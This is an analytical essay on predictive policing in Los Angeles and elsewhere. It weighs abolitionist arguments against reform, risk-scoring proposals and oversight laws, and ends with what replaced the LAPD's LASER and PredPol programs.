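LASER is a good test of the argument because its designers stated its purpose openly. Their 2012 report, quoted in Architecture of Surveillance's *Operation LASER*, describes targeting violent repeat offenders and gang members with "laser-like precision". The "extraction" in the program's full name meant removing these people from the neighborhood. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix* lists targeted arrests first among the program's five goals.

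A surgeon cuts a patient for that patient's own benefit, which limits how well the designers' comparison with laser surgery answers the abolitionist argument. Nobody wants to abolish surgery for injuring people, but in LASER's version the patient is the neighborhood and the person on the list is the tumor, so the comparison leaves out any injury to that person. The coalition objected that programs like this were "pathologizing" individuals and whole neighborhoods, The Intercept reported. Even if LASER had scored everyone correctly, it would have succeeded by removing the people it targeted.

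A defender of LASER could reply that some of those people were shooting their neighbors, who also have a claim not to be injured. To answer this, the abolitionist argument needs a fourth step, which must show either that policing doesn't prevent enough violence to justify the harm or that something less harmful could prevent that violence.

A city could also use the same scores to refer people at high risk of being shot to a jobs program or a hospital counselor, instead of sending police to visit them. *Police Technology and the Danger of Reform* (Rahman, 2022) argues that whether a technology is just depends mostly on who uses it. Its examples are water hoses and dogs, which most people consider harmless but police used against civil rights marchers in the 1960s. LASER's guidance combined offers of services with checks for warrants.

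### Scoring judges instead of defendants

Chelsea Barabas, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, changed her mind about a similar tool after community organizers turned her down. In *Refusal in Data Ethics*, Barabas (2022) describes joining a team in 2016 that wanted to build a platform for auditing the risk scores judges use in bail decisions. The team hoped more transparent and less biased scores would lead judges to release more people.

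The researchers asked a group working on pretrial justice to help design the platform. The group's organizers refused. They thought the main problem was that the scores measured the supposed risk of people awaiting trial, when judges were locking up too many of them. They suggested using the same court data to study the judges.

The team then built a model of judges' decisions, described in *The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process*. Ordinary pretrial tools predict a defendant's "failure to appear" in court. The new model predicted a judge's "failure to adhere" to the Constitution, which the team defined as a bail decision that left someone in jail for more than 48 hours. In the jurisdiction they studied, a judge had to set bail within 24 hours of arrest and review it if the person was still in jail 24 hours later. The team treated longer detention as a sign that the judge had set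 unaffordable bail without due process.

Courts collect personal details about defendants but not about judges, so the team searched the web for judges' ages, education and marital status. They tested which features best predicted long detention and compared several kinds of model. The best was a stochastic boosting machine, a type of model also used in the predictive policing product HunchLab. It had an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. The team compared this with 0.664 for the Public Safety Assessment, a common pretrial tool.

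That comparison shows little about which tool is better, because predicting what a judge will do differs from predicting whether a defendant will come to court. The 48-hour rule was also the team's own test of a constitutional violation, and no court had ruled on the individual cases. The model is more useful for showing that someone has to choose whom to score before anyone can ask how accurate the scores are. Officials seem to have understood this. The state had paused the researchers' original study because it considered using its own data to ask questions about judges too politically risky.

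The team's own tool still used person-based prediction and collected details such as marital status. If scoring people were wrong in itself, scoring judges would be wrong too. Barabas objects to using scores against people with little power, and her tool could not put a judge in jail. In *Beyond Bias* (Barabas, 2019), she argues that the key question about predictive tools is whether they reinforce punitive practices.

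Other abolitionists have accepted computing for different purposes. Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Abolition?*, are designing a language-model assistant with practitioners of restorative justice, in which people who caused harm meet those they harmed to repair the damage. They interviewed nine practitioners and held a design session with six of them. One of their criteria is whether the model's answers account for cases where courts or other official channels would make things worse. The project has not yet shown that the assistant helps anyone, but it is clear evidence that abolitionists who reject LASER can still accept other software.

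### Six uses of the same evidence

If the real disagreement is about what a tool is for, evidence of bias should not settle it. In *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, Ziosi and Pruss (2024) studied how people in Chicago interpreted such evidence. The evidence came from a crime-forecasting algorithm that University of Chicago researchers published in 2022 and no police department had adopted. Its developers found that when crime rose in wealthy neighborhoods, arrests rose there but fell in poor neighborhoods, without a matching fall in crime in the poor neighborhoods. They thought police with limited resources were prioritizing wealthier areas, and recommended allocating patrols by need.

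Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 of the 62 people they approached: seven from community organizations, six researchers and five from the public sector, including two police officers. The interviews averaged 39 minutes. The interviewees used the evidence in six ways.

| Use | What interviewees wanted or did |
|---|---|
| Reform | Allocate patrols more fairly or train officers to recognize their biases |
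| Reaffirm | Keep policing the same places, or buy better technology |
| Reject | Keep predictive tools out of policing |
| Reveal | Collect data on police misconduct |
| Reframe | Treat crime as a result of segregation and lack of investment |
| Repair | Put resources into healthier communities |

One police officer said the algorithm was not biased, because the crimes and the victims were concentrated in Black and Brown neighborhoods. The officer still wanted to try a different approach to AI. A leader of a group that helps people returning from prison thought that no such tool could be neutral and that police should not use one in any form. One of the developers also did not want the algorithm to direct patrols.

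People even disagreed about what "overpoliced" meant. The developers applied the idea to wealthy neighborhoods that got more than their share of protection, while most interviewees from community groups and the public sector meant poor neighborhoods with a heavy police presence. So the developers' finding could support sending more officers to poor areas, the opposite of what many people expect from evidence of police bias.

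The sample is too small to show how common each view is. Interviewees referred the researchers to other interviewees, and only eight of the 18 had direct experience or knowledge of the algorithm. Ziosi and Pruss also state that they oppose such tools. But a small sample is enough to show that people can accept the same evidence and draw incompatible conclusions from it.

### Why arguments about accuracy can backfire

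If a city drops a tool because it is inaccurate, is biased or doesn't reduce crime, the obvious next step is to look for one without that flaw. In Chicago, a developer explained why the team had built another algorithm by saying that all the earlier ones were "doing it wrong".

Researchers faced this problem in 2020, when several groups refused to do this kind of work after the murder of George Floyd. In *Boycott collaboration with police*, a letter in the Notices of the American Mathematical Society, Aougab, Ardila and colleagues (2020) called on mathematicians to stop working with police departments. They cited police brutality and structural racism, and wrote that it was too easy to create a "scientific" veneer for racism. But they also asked for public audits of high-impact algorithms, which makes more sense if some of those algorithms could pass.

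That same June, the Coalition for Critical Technology sent a letter asking the publisher Springer to withdraw a paper on predicting criminality from a photograph of a face. The system's developers were advertising 80 percent accuracy and "no racial bias", according to Filter's *Abolitionist Scientists Challenge Crime Prediction Software Research*. More than 1,000 people signed the letter, which states that "there is simply no way" to build such a system without racial bias, as quoted in Vice's *Over 1000 AI Experts Condemn Racist Algorithms That Claim to Predict Crime*. This is a strong technical claim, and that part of the case would fail if someone built a system that met an agreed standard of fairness.

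In a reply to the mathematicians' boycott letter, Ingrid Daubechies, Ezra Miller and Cynthia Rudin argued that when software turns out to produce racist outcomes, a boycott cuts short the effort to fix it. They also objected that the boycott had no stated demands or conditions for ending. The mathematician Daniel Krashen argued that police patrols will not simply end, and that mathematicians who refuse to help design them give up their influence over police bias.

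*Let's Take Responsibility For Our Math* (2020), a post on an American Mathematical Society blog, tries to answer the call for better algorithms on its own terms. It argues that optimizing for even one outcome is hard, and that police would still decide how to use the result. This is a good reason to doubt that a repair will work, but it doesn't explain why anyone should oppose a repair that does.

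*Towards a Mathematics Beyond Police and Prisons* (2020), by the Just Mathematics Collective, argues that giving police even an algorithm "100% free of racial bias" would be an act of oppression, because the police exist to protect an unjust racial and economic order. The collective compares the critics' offer of help with an offer to equip slave catchers with more humane technology. It says the boycott has no conditions for ending because none would make collaboration acceptable.

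This position doesn't depend on how good the algorithm is, but it will persuade only people who already share the collective's view of the police. The argument that a tool is faulty can persuade a police commissioner, an accountant and an abolitionist alike. The coalition used both arguments in Los Angeles, where it rejected predictive policing in any form but also cited people who thought PredPol didn't work.

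Barabas also objects to trying to prove harm because the data often leave it out. A state official once suggested that her team use court records to evaluate electronic monitoring of people awaiting trial. James Kilgore, a researcher and organizer, warned them about a well-known study of monitoring that controlled for 122 variables but not for housing, employment or how strict the supervising officer was. The team declined the project because court records would have left out much of what monitoring does to people.

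She also thinks demands for evidence are lopsided. In 2020, a Harvard lab began a trial to test whether having a lawyer at a first court appearance helps people get out of jail, even though there was already evidence that it did and COVID-19 was spreading in jails. Katy Naples-Mitchell, also at Harvard, observed that governments expand policing and jails on much weaker proof than they require before shrinking them.

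Barabas concludes that proof of harm rarely leads to accountability. LASER is at least a partial exception, because the police's own records and the 2019 audit helped end it.

### Whether officers' judgment would be worse

Police who stop using forecasting software still make predictions. An officer deciding which corner to watch or whom to question is guessing from past experience, and nobody can inspect how the guess was made. The law professor Sandra Mayson makes the best-known version of this objection in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019). She argues that every method of prediction projects the past into the future, so in a racially unequal society any method will reproduce that inequality. This is as true of a judge's intuition as of software, but software makes the inequality easier to see, and going back to intuition would hide it again without removing it.

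There is evidence that human judgment can be worse. Salib cites a 2018 study estimating that an algorithm could cut pretrial detention by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime, which implies that judges were detaining many low-risk people while releasing riskier ones. The squares PredPol picked contained more crime than the ones the analysts picked. One researcher whom Ziosi and Pruss interviewed said that people give too much weight to old criminal records, while a formula can give those records less weight each year.

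Rahman accepts much of this objection but draws the opposite conclusion. He asks what is left, if police stop using data, besides the subjective racism that data was supposed to replace. He finds neither method acceptable and sees this as a reason to end policing. Abolitionists can also reply that the tools do not replace officers' judgment. Ziosi and Pruss cite the sociologist Sarah Brayne's argument that predictive policing moves officers' discretion to stages the public is less likely to see. Under LASER, officers still decided whom to question and what to do about people with high scores.

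A city that will still have police next year must choose some way of deploying them, so Rahman's answer is of little use to it. Mayson's objection is strong in that situation, although it does not justify every tool that beats intuition. An abolitionist could agree with most of what Mayson herself recommends. She argues that officials should not use a risk to justify coercion if they cannot measure it without racial distortion, and that they should respond to risk with support rather than restraint where possible.

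### People who want protection

Crime harms people too, and its victims often live in the neighborhoods that police watch most. A researcher told Ziosi and Pruss that residents facing high levels of violence ask for more police, and that their neighborhoods are both overpoliced and underpoliced. A police officer called the residents who want officers there the "silent majority".

Salib cites evidence that even moderate across-the-board cuts to police and prisons substantially increase serious crime, and argues that poor and non-white Americans would suffer most from larger cuts. The Just Mathematics Collective asserts that there is little evidence that policing reduces harm. This claim is hard to reconcile with trials of hot spots policing, which found that extra patrols reduce crime. Those trials did not test whether some other use of the money would have reduced crime more.

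Several of the community organizers in Chicago made that second argument. One compared the criminal legal system to a hospital with only an emergency room, and wanted more investment in addressing the conditions that lead to crime. This is a good argument for that investment, but it does not show that a city can remove its existing response to crime first.

The same organizer said that older Black residents ask for more police because it is "the only tool they know". That may be true of some, but others may know the alternatives and doubt they would work soon enough. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the view, which Ziosi and Pruss share, that the people most affected should guide the response. We can't tell from their interviews what residents of high-crime areas want, because the clearest statements that residents want more police came from researchers and police officers.

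### Shelby's case against full abolition

In *The Idea of Prison Abolition* (2022), the philosopher Tommie Shelby examines the case for ending prisons, mainly as Angela Davis makes it. He agrees that American prisons are deeply unjust, but argues that a society may use imprisonment to prevent serious wrongs such as murder and rape, if it does so humanely and nothing less harmful would be enough. Abuse, overcrowding and racial disparity are common in prisons, but he thinks imprisonment can exist without them. Good schools, jobs and restorative justice would probably not prevent all serious violence, even in a just society. Shelby therefore supports using prison much less and reforming what remains.

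Even if the stops and arrests that predictive policing directs injure people, it doesn't necessarily follow that nobody should direct them. Some injuries may be justified because they prevent worse ones.

Abolitionists reply that Shelby defends an institution that does not exist. The Just Mathematics Collective traces American police to slave patrols and private strikebreakers, and regards racism as an inevitable consequence of what police are for. Rahman connects data-driven reform with August Vollmer, a Los Angeles police chief in the 1920s who championed scientific policing and included eugenics in his training curriculum. These histories justify suspicion, but they do not prove that the institution cannot change. The stronger reply is that reformers have long promised humane versions of the institution and should now bear the burden of proof.

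Even if Shelby is right about prisons, his argument does not justify LASER. He defends confining people for serious wrongs, which normally requires a conviction. Police pursued the people on LASER's list over a forecast of what they might do.

### Using prediction to shrink the system

Salib's proposal is the hardest for abolitionists to answer because it starts from their own premises. He agrees that policing and prison do enormous harm and that reform can't remove most of it. But he notes that support for defunding the police among Democrats fell from 41 percent in June 2020 to 25 percent in 2021 as homicides rose. He concludes that abolition needs a way to avoid increasing crime.

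He proposes ranking people or places by predicted risk and starting with the lowest. A state would release the prisoners least likely to commit another crime, then the next least likely, and stop just before crime began to rise. He estimates that existing algorithms could achieve a lot this way without increasing crime.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in pretrial detention | 18.5% | 41.9% |
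| Parole-eligible prisoners released | 50% | 80% |
| Cut in police street stops | 42% | 88% |

New York parole boards released about 20 percent of eligible prisoners during most of the period used for the parole estimate. Releasing 80 percent instead would cut the number kept in prison at this stage by three quarters.

Salib also thinks that police could leave at least half of city blocks without increasing crime. The evidence for this is weaker, because the PredPol trial he cites did not test what happens when police withdraw from the unmarked squares.

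He argues that the usual measures of fairness would misjudge his plan. Imagine a country with a million prisoners, 33 percent of them Black, where Black people are 12 percent of the population. If the fair share is 12 percent, the number of people imprisoned because of their race is

1,000,000 × (0.33 − 0.12) = 210,000

Now suppose his policy cuts the prison population to 100,000, of whom 40 percent are Black. The Black share has gone up, so a standard measure of fairness would rate the policy as worse. But the number imprisoned because of their race has fallen by 87 percent:

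100,000 × (0.40 − 0.12) = 28,000

Salib calls this percentage reduction "bias-impact". It shows a weakness in measures based only on how harm is distributed, because total harm matters too. Almost anyone in prison would prefer the second country.

Abolitionists have two main replies. First, Barabas warns that such data become a basis for dividing people into those who deserve help and those who do not. Salib's plan would label the people who stay in prison as dangerous on seemingly scientific grounds, which could make their release harder to win. Second, the point where crime "begins to rise" depends on which crimes officials count. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that deciding to predict, choosing what to predict and choosing how to measure accuracy are all value judgments.

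The more practical reply is that officials may not use the tools to shrink anything. Barabas reports that pretrial scores have made little difference to judges' release decisions. Judges in Virginia changed their sentencing when they first got a risk tool but relied on it less over time, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignore a sentencing tool's recommendations. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures.

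Salib acknowledges that no jurisdiction has achieved the reductions he describes. He blames badly designed policies and probably the wrong algorithms, and thinks legislators could easily fix the main problems. The evidence about judges counts against tools that officials are free to ignore, but much less against a law requiring release below a certain score.

The equivalent for police would be a legal limit on stops or patrols, whereas LASER set a minimum of 12 names. Abolitionists could support the limit and ask why it needs an algorithm. Salib would answer that officers who chose their 250 stops without one would choose worse ones, and that the resulting crime would soon lead voters to lift the limit.

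## Whether reform strengthens the police

A reform such as a legal cap on stops would take power away from the police. But the coalition argues that reforms usually end in co-optation, in which an institution adopts its critics' language or proposals in a way that keeps or increases its power. In its LPE Project essay, the coalition calls professional reform groups a form of counterinsurgency and compares their effect to that of FBI operations against radical movements.

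The claim has four steps:

1. Reformers supply a justification for a police program, or a procedure for approving one.
2. Police adopt it.
3. Police budgets and powers grow as a result.
4. Opposition weakens because people think someone has dealt with the problem.

In *An Appeal to Advocates* (2016), the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition accepted that supporters of a surveillance law in Santa Clara County, California, meant well. It still argued that the law would legitimize surveillance, attract more money for it and become harder to abolish once it was part of routine police work.

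The coalition has much better evidence for the first two steps than for the last two. Some of it comes from emails it obtained through records requests. No direct reply from the people and groups the coalition names has been found, so this section relies on their other statements and work.

### Where the justifications came from

In 2014, the Vera Institute of Justice, a national nonprofit, published a report with the Bureau of Justice Assistance. According to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Data-Driven Policing*, the report called predictive policing a new "paradigm", gave LASER as an example and urged departments to adopt data-driven strategies. When people in Los Angeles opposed LASER, LAPD officials cited the report to defend the program.

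If that account is right, the first two steps happened. But the police already had something to cite before Vera's approval, because the Bureau of Justice Assistance had paid for LASER and published its designers' favorable account of it in 2012. The LAPD started extending the program beyond Newton in 2015, the year after Vera's report, but the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General attributes the timing to high violent crime in the next three divisions the year before. Vera may have made LASER more respectable, but there is no sign that it determined how far the program spread.

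The emails from Andrew Ferguson, the law professor, are more awkward for reformers. The coalition reports that he wrote to an LAPD deputy chief a month after LASER ended to suggest "predictive policing 2.0". He proposed a "pivot to a more police accountability focus". He also asked a product manager for another company's predictive software whether it had considered a new product branded for police accountability. He wrote that it could work the same way as the existing product but "would be just pitched differently". A year later, the LAPD announced a data framework that promised accountability, and PredPol's maker then rebranded along similar lines.

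However, the department was already moving in this direction. The 2019 audit, published two months before Ferguson's email, mentions a plan to adopt "precision policing", which combines crime analysis with neighborhood engagement. Ferguson's advice may therefore have changed nothing, but a prominent critic of predictive policing was still recommending that a company keep its product and change the sales pitch, which is very close to what the coalition means by co-optation.

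Ferguson's published views are more critical of the police. His *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (2022) covers three approaches to police surveillance technology, which are to trust police with it, ban it or regulate it through technical rules and audits. The Regulatory Review's *The “Tyrant Test” for New Surveillance Technologies* (2022) reports that he finds all three lacking. He would instead require checks and balances modeled on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. He later told the podcast host Kelly Hayes that predictive policing had largely failed and that activists had spent almost a decade pushing against it.

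Data could also help hold police accountable in practice. In an interview in the Police Executive Research Forum's *How LAPD is using artificial intelligence to study policing* (2023), Chief Moore discussed a study, involving the University of Southern California, of his department's work. He said the announcement had worried rank-and-file officers and that the department was risking findings it might not agree with. Whether such a study constrains anyone depends on what the department does with the results.

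### The Policing Project's funders

The Policing Project, a nonprofit at New York University's law school, helps police departments write rules for technology. Its funders include Microsoft, Amazon, Axon, Mark43 and ShotSpotter, all of which sell software to police, according to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *The Ghosts of White Supremacy in AI Reform*. ShotSpotter's chief executive also sat on the project's advisory board.

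In 2017, the LAPD hired the Policing Project to help with its body camera policies. Once the policies were in place, the department paid Axon more than $36 million for cameras and for storing and analyzing the footage. The coalition also describes a 2020 meeting at which Barry Friedman, the project's founder, offered to help the LAPD "overcome the negative perceptions of tech". When a law school dean withdrew her support for the project's work in Los Angeles, Friedman wrote to LAPD officials that her decision made him "feel for your position all the more".

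This is a serious conflict of interest, because a group that depends on vendors has a reason to prefer rules to bans. But the payment to Axon does not show that the LAPD would have bought fewer cameras without the consultation. The department's purchasing plans from before 2017 would be better evidence. It would also help to compare the project's advice on its funders' products with its advice on other companies' products.

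Some of the project's work could reduce policing. The Policing Project and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) concluded in a joint report that the country's approach to traffic safety had failed, and the project wants less reliance on police enforcement. The alternatives it recommends include safer roads and "targeted technology". Of these two, only the technology is something police vendors might sell.

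### Whether budgets and powers grew

Brian Hofer runs Secure Justice, a nonprofit that promotes laws requiring police to get approval for surveillance technology. LAPD officials hosted a presentation by Hofer and introduced him as an expert. According to emails the coalition obtained, he had already told the police in private that "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected" under the model he was proposing. Two months after the public presentation, the coalition says, the LAPD packaged his proposals into a request for an extra $213 million.

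Of all the coalition's examples, this one most directly links a reform to the size of the police budget. But the request doesn't show that the department received the money, and the department had other reasons to ask for it. In a separate letter, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition itself linked the department's budget plans to the 2028 Olympics. It would help to know how much of the $213 million was for anything Hofer had proposed.

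New York's POST Act, passed during the protests of June 2020, is different because it doesn't require the police to get anyone's approval for surveillance technology. As the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Fuck the Police, Trust the People* (2020) explains, the police department writes a policy for each technology, including its own estimate of the impact, and posts it online. The public has 45 days to comment. The police must consider the comments, but nobody can make them change the policy or explain their decision.

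The politicians and lawyers behind the act called it "tremendous" and "vital", but within months, according to the coalition, its supporters were calling it "weak" and accusing the police of evading it. Abolitionists had predicted this. But a disclosure law this weak gives police few powers they did not already have. The coalition also mentions a billion-dollar increase in the department's budget, but it says politicians had backed the increase before they passed the law. New York is good evidence that a reform can achieve little, but much weaker evidence that this reform made the police stronger.

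Los Angeles shows what can happen without an oversight law. In 2017, the coalition and other groups forced the ACLU and its allies to withdraw a proposed city ordinance. They then helped defeat SB 1186, a bill that would have applied the approval model across California. Blocking these measures did not stop surveillance from growing in Los Angeles. The LAPD had used automated license plate readers for 16 years by the time it wrote its first policy for them in December 2020. An audit had found 320 million images in the system, which all 13,000 employees could access, according to Knock LA, a local news outlet. The coalition could still argue that an oversight law would have made this worse.

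### What oversight laws have blocked or changed

Hofer's remark to the police is less damning than it sounds, because "permanently rejected" leaves out proposals that a council delayed or narrowed, and any that police never submitted because they expected to lose.

The approval model grew out of a successful campaign in Oakland. The city was about to extend a port security system citywide when advocacy groups got the expansion canceled, according to an article reposted by MesaZona (2021). The groups also won a temporary committee to write privacy policies, which became an early version of the model. The ACLU now promotes the model nationally as Community Control Over Police Surveillance. The cancellation is better evidence for organizing than for oversight laws, because Oakland did not yet have such a law.

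The laws differ in who has the final say:

| City | What police must do | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Publish a policy and consider comments | Nobody outside the department |
| Oakland | Submit the technology for review | Privacy commission and city council |
| San Francisco | Meet a legal test of costs, rights and unequal effects | Board of Supervisors |
| San Diego, as passed in 2022 | Submit an impact report and a use policy | City council, after advice from a privacy board |

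The ACLU of Northern California's *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies* welcomed Oakland's law as protection against secret and invasive surveillance. The law works less well if police withhold information. Meyer (2022), in *Public Comment BOPC 4/18/2022*, objected to the role of Hofer, a member of Oakland's privacy commission, in writing a technology policy for the LAPD. The letter, one of several with nearly the same text, stated that the commission had failed for years to get records from the city's police. In the MesaZona article, Hofer admitted that advocates "did naively believe that law enforcement would be truthful" about the pros and cons of new tools.

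San Francisco's law gives opponents more ways to challenge police technology than the POST Act does. The board may approve a technology only if its benefits outweigh its costs, the policy protects civil rights and no group suffers a disparate impact. The POST Act has no similar test. In a letter published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF, 2022), a group of organizations used the test against a police camera policy, arguing that the police had not presented the required evidence. The test does not guarantee a refusal, because the board decides whether the police have met it. People can also sue over violations that the city fails to correct within 30 days of being notified, according to OccupySF.

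San Diego's law is evidence both for and against the coalition. Before passing it, the council gave in to police pressure and exempted local officers serving on federal task forces, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2022). The police would have had little reason to seek an exemption if the law had mainly served them. But the council later voted to cut many of the provisions meant to ensure public transparency, EFF reported, so people who had spent years winning the law lost much of it.

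San Francisco and Oakland both have approval laws, and both have also banned police use of facial recognition. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition cited those bans when it demanded one for Los Angeles. The bans count against the coalition's 2016 warning that oversight laws make surveillance harder to abolish, although two cities with strong privacy movements may not be typical.

The ACLU is also harder to classify than the coalition's argument suggests. In 2015, the coalition obtained emails in which a local ACLU official had sent a draft of its model law to an LAPD deputy chief and asked for any concerns. The coalition says the ACLU never sought similar advice from the people most affected by surveillance. But the ACLU of Southern California later joined the coalition and more than two dozen other organizations in rejecting an LAPD plan for a technology advisory board. They wrote in the Stop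 LAPD Spying Coalition's *Community Letter Opposing “Community-Police Advisory Board for Technology”* that the plan's real purpose was to give the police "impunity and political cover". The ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance Toolkit* (2024) includes a template letter for opposing the purchase of license plate readers outright.

### Whether opposition weakens

The coalition's best example is Commissioner Bonner, a potential ally who asked for a pause in April 2019 but welcomed the department's reforms that October.

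They did not satisfy the protesters, who were still campaigning against PredPol when the program ended the following April. In July 2026, the LAPD paused its contract with Flock Safety, which makes license plate readers. The department's chief information officer cited concerns about who owned the data, according to Knock LA, while the coalition credited its own organizing, which had continued through six years under the new framework.

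One persistent group is a poor measure of opposition as a whole, because the fourth step is mostly about people who might have joined but did not, and nobody has counted them. In San Diego, a coalition of community organizations fought for the oversight law after people discovered that smart streetlights the city had installed could be used for surveillance. That campaign may have drawn in people who would never have joined one to abolish the police. This would count somewhat in its favor under Akbar's definition of a non-reformist reform.

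### The audit the coalition asked for

In 2020, the coalition wrote that decades of transparency laws, civilian oversight and self-auditing had "done nothing to reduce the power of the carceral state". Yet LASER had ended in 2019, a month after an audit by the Police Commission's own Inspector General. The coalition had asked for that audit. The MoveOn petition *LAPD Must Rescind Predictive Policing programs PredPol and Operation LASER Immediately!* also demanded a thorough audit, along with the programs' immediate end.

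The commission had invited critics to present at its 2018 hearing, MyNewsLA reported. When it ordered the audit in August 2018, Commissioner McClain-Hill said of the offender bulletins that she was "of the mind that they should be discontinued", according to Courthouse News. At the same meeting, Khan called anything short of dismantling the programs "smoke and mirrors". In its October 2019 letter, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition called the commission a failure but praised McClain-Hill as an example of what a member of such a board could do.

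The coalition thinks the commission should not exist, but in *Data-Driven Policing* it explains that it treats the commission's meetings as "sites of direct action, collective education, and political agitation". Coalition members attend every week to watch and confront police leaders, not to help them improve policy. The auditors' behavior largely fit the co-optation argument, since they recommended repairs and praised the department's openness. But outside pressure turned their findings into a reason to end LASER.

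This account is reasonable, but it weakens the general claim. The coalition's lawsuit had produced documents, but the auditors could also examine the offender database and visit the divisions. Their findings made the program much harder for Moore to defend. If an oversight body can produce evidence that helps end a program, the effect of oversight depends partly on whether anyone is organized to use that evidence.

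Members of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition sometimes seem to agree that transparency and audits don't only help the police. Garcia told CBS News that making predictive policing more transparent was part of the group's victory. In June 2021, the coalition complained that the Inspector General had published no annual audit of Suspicious Activity Reporting for any year after 2017. That complaint makes little sense if audits only help the police, unless the coalition only wanted to embarrass the auditors.

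### What evidence would settle the question

To show that reform entrenches policing, researchers would need to estimate what would have happened without the reform. They could compare cities that adopted an approval law with similar cities that considered one but didn't adopt it, for several years before and after each city's decision. Useful measures would include surveillance spending and the numbers of police stops and canceled tools.

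Suppose annual spending rises from $10 million to $16 million in cities with the law, and from $10 million to $13 million in the others. The extra $3 million would support the coalition if spending in both groups had been growing at the same rate beforehand. A smaller rise in spending in cities with the law would count against the coalition. The figures should come from budgets and contracts, because cities with disclosure laws reveal more of their surveillance and would otherwise appear to have more of it.

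The timing of these laws is also a problem, because Oakland and San Diego passed them after public fights over particular systems and might have changed their spending anyway. Opposition is even harder to measure, though researchers could track attendance at hearings and membership in campaign groups.

No published study appears to have made this comparison. *Against Accountability* (2022), a dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, examines police oversight in the city and traces its history back to the Watts uprising of 1965. A history of one city can show how officials used reform, but it cannot show how large the police would have become without it. The coalition's cases have the same limitation, and the coalition chose them because they went badly. Supporters of oversight laws also lack this evidence, because a growing list of cities with such laws does not show that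 police in those cities use less surveillance.

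## What replaced the programs, and whether bans last

The LAPD launched a new framework for using data in April 2020, the same month it dropped PredPol. Whether predictive policing in Los Angeles ended that month depends on what had to end:

- the contract, if police stop dealing with a particular vendor
- the software, if they stop using a particular formula or scoring system
- the practice, if they stop using past data to decide which places or people to watch
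- the purpose, if they stop singling out places and people to get ahead of crime, whatever tool they use.

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol's software, and the contract ended. LASER was the department's own program, and its points, bulletins and zones ended in 2019. It is harder to judge whether the practice ended too, and the best evidence is the department's guidebook to the new framework.

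### What the 2020 framework kept

The department named the framework Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing, although an earlier statement to CBS News had called it "Data-Driven". Ten members of the department wrote the guidebook, *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021). They present the framework as a continuation of the department's earlier work, tracing it to data-driven strategies that began in 2009 with federal money, some of it from the agency that paid for LASER. They credit this approach with a decade of falling crime. One of the ten, Detective David Gamero, appears to be the Dave Gamero who co-wrote the 2012 report on LASER.

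| | LASER and PredPol | The 2020 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Finding places | Maps of gun crime; PredPol's formula | Heat maps and reviews of past crime |
| Size of the smallest targets | Squares 150 meters (about 500 feet) wide | One or two street blocks of 500 to 1,000 feet |
| Choosing people | Points for gang membership, parole or probation, arrests and police contacts | People on parole, probation or similar supervision for certain crimes |
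| Searching databases | Palantir | Palantir |
| Checking patrol time | GPS in patrol cars | Location tracking of officers |

One method in the guidebook is kernel density estimation, which treats each recorded crime as a source of risk that falls with distance, then adds up the risk at each location. Suppose a burglary counts as 1 at its own address, 0.61 at 100 meters and 0.14 at 200 meters. If burglars hit three houses in a line, each 100 meters from the next, the middle house scores 1 + 0.61 + 0.61 = 2.22 and the outer two score 1.75 each. A burgled house with no other burglaries for blocks around scores 1.

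This heat map has no formula for aftershocks, but a commander who sends officers to the area with the most recorded crime is still predicting that crime will continue there. Most of the squares PredPol marked had long records of crime, so a heat map covering a long enough period would probably mark many of them too.

The guidebook limits this analysis to "only" four kinds of data, such as the type and location of the crime, but a fifth item on its list allows anything else necessary for investigations or operations, including information about suspects.

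The framework made a bigger change to how police choose people. Each division identifies people under supervision for a violent offense, or for a property crime that particularly concerns the division. If car thefts surge, for example, officers might check on local residents who are on parole for stealing cars. The guidebook's description of this strategy includes no points or count of police contacts, so officers can no longer move someone up a list just by stopping them. But California police can search people on parole without a warrant or any specific suspicion, so a visit can be more intrusive than one to someone LASER listed for old arrests.

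Architecture of Surveillance's *Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing (DICFP)* describes the framework as having many of the same elements as LASER, "renamed and reorganized". That is a fair description of how the framework targets places, but it overstates the similarity in how it targets people. The framework's guidebook also proposes some responses that need few officers, such as lighting a dark alley where people spray graffiti, though it recommends adding surveillance cameras there as well.

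The department also kept pursuing the programs' purpose. Purves, Davis and Gilbert point out in *5 Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* that the department's strategic plan for 2019 to 2021 put "enhancing data-driven policing" first among its activities for reducing crime.

### What happened to PredPol's business

PredPol became Geolitica in 2021 and stopped operating at the end of 2023. According to The Markup, SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers but not its senior leaders. SoundThinking also set out to acquire some of Geolitica's intellectual property and moved Geolitica's customers to ResourceRouter, its own patrol management software. Sam Klepper, a SoundThinking executive, said the company had bought none of Geolitica's crime prediction technology or source code.

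If so, PredPol's formula may no longer be sold. But SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab, another predictive policing product, in 2018, so it may not have needed the formula. Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas* (2023) predicted that the sale would make no immediate difference to people the police already treated badly.

Geolitica had been moving away from forecasts before it closed. It offered police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automated daily patrol guidance. The two cheaper levels let a department choose its own patrol locations and see where its officers had been, and San Ramon bought the cheapest.

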